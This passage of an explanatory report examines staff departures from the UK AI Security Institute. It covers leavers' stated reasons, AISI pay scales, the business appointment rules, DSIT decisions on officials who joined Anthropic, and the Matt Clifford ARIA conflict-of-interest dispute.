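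Krueger said he quit mainly because he could not continue his public outreach and because he thought the work inadequate. He said he had other reasons but did not list them.

Other leavers have said less about why they left. When Nitarshan Rajkumar, the ministerial adviser who helped to create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024, he called his time there "an honour and a privilege" and said there was plenty left to do. His statement gave no reason for leaving. Reed joined 80,000 Hours because it seemed one of the best places to understand what the future holds, but that cannot explain why Reed left AISI, since Reed worked at GovAI in between. Wallich criticised promotion and clearance but did not say that either made him leave.

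Of the 12 named leavers, only Irving and Krueger are known to have said publicly why they left AISI. An official farewell may reveal little about why someone left. Hogarth's statement that Krueger was returning to academic work and AI safety advocacy was accurate, and it fits Krueger's wish to speak in public, but it gave no indication that Krueger also thought the institute's work inadequate.

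## What official documents show about pay, rules and conflicts of interest

AISI pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, far less than AI companies have offered some of them. Staff who leave must follow the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs civil servants may take afterwards. Departments publish their decisions under these rules only for senior staff, and no AISI post appears in the decisions DSIT published for January 2025 to March 2026.

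### Pay

AISI pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* job advert, which closed in July 2026, gives the full scale. An August advert, *Expression of Interest*, repeats it.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
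| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the total. Staff receive it in their normal pay and can spend it as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The main drawback is that AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. At Level 7 the contribution is about £21,600 a year, roughly half what it would be if AISI contributed on the whole £145,000.

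Maximum pay seems to have stayed the same for some time. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, which appears to be an older advert, also offered £145,000 at Level 7, but with a base of £68,770. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the only gain was about £1,700 a year in pension contributions. The director's pay is not much higher. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertised the post in 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500.

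The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even $2 million would be about ten times AISI's £145,000, but the newspaper did not say whether these were annual figures, how much was in shares or whether the jobs were in London. Offers of that size probably went to sought-after researchers, so they are a poor guide to what a typical AISI engineer would earn at OpenAI or Google DeepMind in London. Advertised London salaries for similar jobs would be a fairer comparison, but the article gives none.

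The pay gap may also have less to do with departures than one would expect from its size. Six of the 12 named leavers went to nonprofits, and neither Irving nor Krueger gave pay as a reason for leaving.

### Turnover, vacancies and contracts

The share of staff who leave AISI each year does not appear in AISI's job adverts, in the Civil Service Commission's account of how AISI recruits or in the summary of a Commons committee's November 2026 report on AI safety. The most likely places to find it are departmental accounts and ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. Calculating it requires the number of people who left in a year and the average number who worked there that year.

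Job adverts are a weak substitute for data on departures. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed eight openings, four of which only invited expressions of interest. By late November it had no technical vacancies. AISI may have filled the posts, run short of money or paused hiring during its move to the Cabinet Office. Adverts also don't usually show whether a post is new or somebody has just left it.

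AISI's careers page lists Yarin Gal as "Former Research Director", so he no longer holds that post, though he may still work for AISI in another role. If he has left AISI, he would be the thirteenth named leaver and the third to go to a university.

Fixed-term contracts probably account for some departures. According to the Civil Service Commission, AISI wanted to appoint specialists without open competition partly because these specialists normally expect to start work within a week of applying. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* explains that such appointments can last at most two years below the senior grades. The terms of the 15 people on the commission's 2025 list end in 2027, so AISI could lose several of them that year if they don't get new terms.

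### The rules on jobs after government

The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, last updated in October 2025, cover all civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts. The rules are meant to stop officials from favouring a company in the hope of a job there, and from exploiting contacts or confidential information after they leave. They are also meant to stop companies from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring officials who have seen competitors' secrets, which is a particular risk at AISI because its staff test unreleased models from rival companies.

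The process depends on the leaver's grade.

| Grade | How long the rules last | When an application is necessary | Who decides | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director general and above | Two years | For every new job | Prime Minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | The commission's advice |
| Director or deputy director | Two years | If the job meets one of seven conditions | Department | A summary |
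| Below deputy director | Usually one year | If the job meets one of seven conditions | Department | Normally none |

Most people leaving AISI would therefore start by checking the seven conditions. Leavers must apply if, for example, they had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years, saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors or helped to develop policy that affects it. A tester who joins a company whose models they tested would almost certainly have to apply, while a researcher moving to a university with no connection to their AISI work might not.

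The rules are less clear about people on loan to the government, such as Saffron Huang. They mention civil servants seconded to other organisations but not people seconded into government.

Anyone who has to apply for approval must do so before accepting or announcing the job. A manager normally countersigns the form. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants - Guidance* provides a shorter form for lower-risk work, including academic research and unpaid roles. The department then decides whether to approve the job and on what conditions. Conditions can last up to two years from the person's last day of paid service. The department can impose a waiting period, ban the person from lobbying the government for the new employer or keep them away from part of the employer's business. It must tell the employer about any conditions, and it may pay the person while they wait.

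A standard waiting period of at least three months applies only to permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in each department. The standard two-year lobbying ban applies to directors general and above. For staff below that level, the department decides whether to impose either restriction.

Under the guidance, returning to a former profession counts as less risky, which could help someone like Tomek Korbak, who worked at Anthropic before AISI and OpenAI after it. Former officials under a lobbying ban can still share published research and respond to the government's requests for information, but they cannot ask for meetings on their employer's behalf or promote its position unprompted.

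Compliance with the Business Appointment Rules is hard to judge from outside. Departments handle most applications themselves, according to the Civil Service Commission's *The audit process*, and the commission published its first audit of how they do this only in September 2026. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reported that an ethics watchdog had urged the government in July to consider penalties. In November the commission published a review of the rules for senior officials, so those rules may soon change.

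### Published decisions

DSIT published six decisions for 2025 and four for January to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). None of the ten was about a post at AISI. Krueger and Herbie Bradley left in 2024 and Irving in mid-2026, so any published decisions about them would be in files for other periods. Decisions about more junior researchers may never appear, because DSIT publishes them only for directors, deputy directors and people of equivalent rank.

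It is unclear whether AISI's best-paid researchers rank as senior officials. The Civil Service Commission publishes the appointments of some AISI engineers, apparently because their pay matches that of senior officials. If DSIT had applied the same pay test to departures, it would have published decisions about those too.

The closest comparisons are two officials who left for Anthropic. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February 2025 and started there 18 days later. DSIT told McGregor not to deal with the UK government for three months and not to lobby it on Anthropic's behalf for a year, but allowed work on a recent agreement between the government and Anthropic. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and started at Anthropic the next day. DSIT imposed no waiting period or lobbying ban on Lowe, only conditions that appear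 in all its 2025 decisions, such as not using privileged information.

If DSIT treated AISI's engineers like Lowe, they could join an AI company immediately. This is a guess from one case, though, and Lowe may have seen fewer secrets of Anthropic's competitors than an AISI tester would.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

A much more public dispute in September 2026 concerned ARIA, the government agency that funds high-risk research, rather than AISI. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America and planned to remain chair. He had helped create AISI and was vice-chair of its advisory board, but he was not on its staff.

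Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she wrote that ARIA invests public money in research, much of it related to AI, and that keeping both jobs created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, what would protect commercially valuable information, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal (stepping back from decisions in which one has a competing interest).

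The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported ARIA's reply that the business and science department had already reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, including Clifford's recusal wherever a conflict could arise. ARIA pays for a commercial licence from Anthropic, but Anthropic said Clifford took no part in discussions about it and could not see them. According to The Next Web, nobody had alleged that he did anything improper.

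On 7 September, five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work. The business and science secretary asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). Clifford agreed, "with appropriate safeguards", so he would hold both posts for two more months under an arrangement much like the one Onwurah had criticised. She welcomed his resignation but still wanted to see the government's assessment of the conflict. She had asked for a reply by 18 September, and it is unclear whether Narayan sent one.

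Clifford had stepped down as the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2025, The Stack noted, and Onwurah objected to the public job he was keeping. The case is therefore more relevant to people who combine a role at AISI with outside interests, and is a poor guide to how the government would treat an AISI researcher who resigned to join Anthropic. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined AISI, The New York Times reported. Selling removed his financial interest, which recusal would have left in place. It was also expensive, because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026.

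### Whether departures harm AISI

Losing a few senior researchers could do AISI a lot of damage, because they are the hardest staff for it to recruit. In its summary, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) attributes AISI's success to its access to talent and to companies' voluntary cooperation, and says that both need protecting. The committee also wants Britain to "constantly refresh" its expertise, which would be hard without some turnover. The summary does not name any test or project that suffered because someone left.

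Resolution, Irving's nonprofit, wrote that funders already struggled to find enough experienced researchers to start new organisations, and that "we may contribute to this shortage by attempting to recruit the same people". It hopes to compensate by publishing openly and sharing its tools with other organisations.

Resolution also has no plans to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so AISI could lose mentors to Resolution and keep the junior researchers who need them. This is conjecture, since Resolution was writing about alignment research in general and gave no figures for AISI.

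Departures could also weaken AISI's independence if testers go easy on companies they hope to join. AISI has a separate reason to stay on good terms with these companies, because it depends on them for access. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described how the government asked AI companies in 2023 for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but dropped the request after they resisted. Officials decided that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more. If AISI softened a finding, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was a tester's career plans or the need for access.

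The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. This is some evidence that its testers are not going easy on anyone, but it is limited because outsiders cannot see the results AISI keeps private.

Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the government's position when it later argues for caution, according to The Next Web. This concern applies more to policy officials such as McGregor than to researchers who test models.

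The public could also benefit if former AISI staff make AI companies safer. What Korbak and Ollie Matthews learned at AISI is probably useful in their safety work at OpenAI, but their biographies include no examples of changes OpenAI made because of it.

Movement into AISI is better documented. TIME reported that by January 2025 AISI had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's technical staff also grew, so more people joined than left, although the headcounts do not show whether the newcomers were as experienced as those who left.

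Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests that they never planned to stay. They might not have come if they had expected a long wait before returning to industry. Pat McFadden, the minister behind the 2025 reform of the business appointment rules, said the old system was "too slow and puts people off government roles", according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. He was talking about government in general, but the same could be true of AISI. Tighter rules might protect its independence but also make it harder to recruit for the posts that are already hardest to fill.
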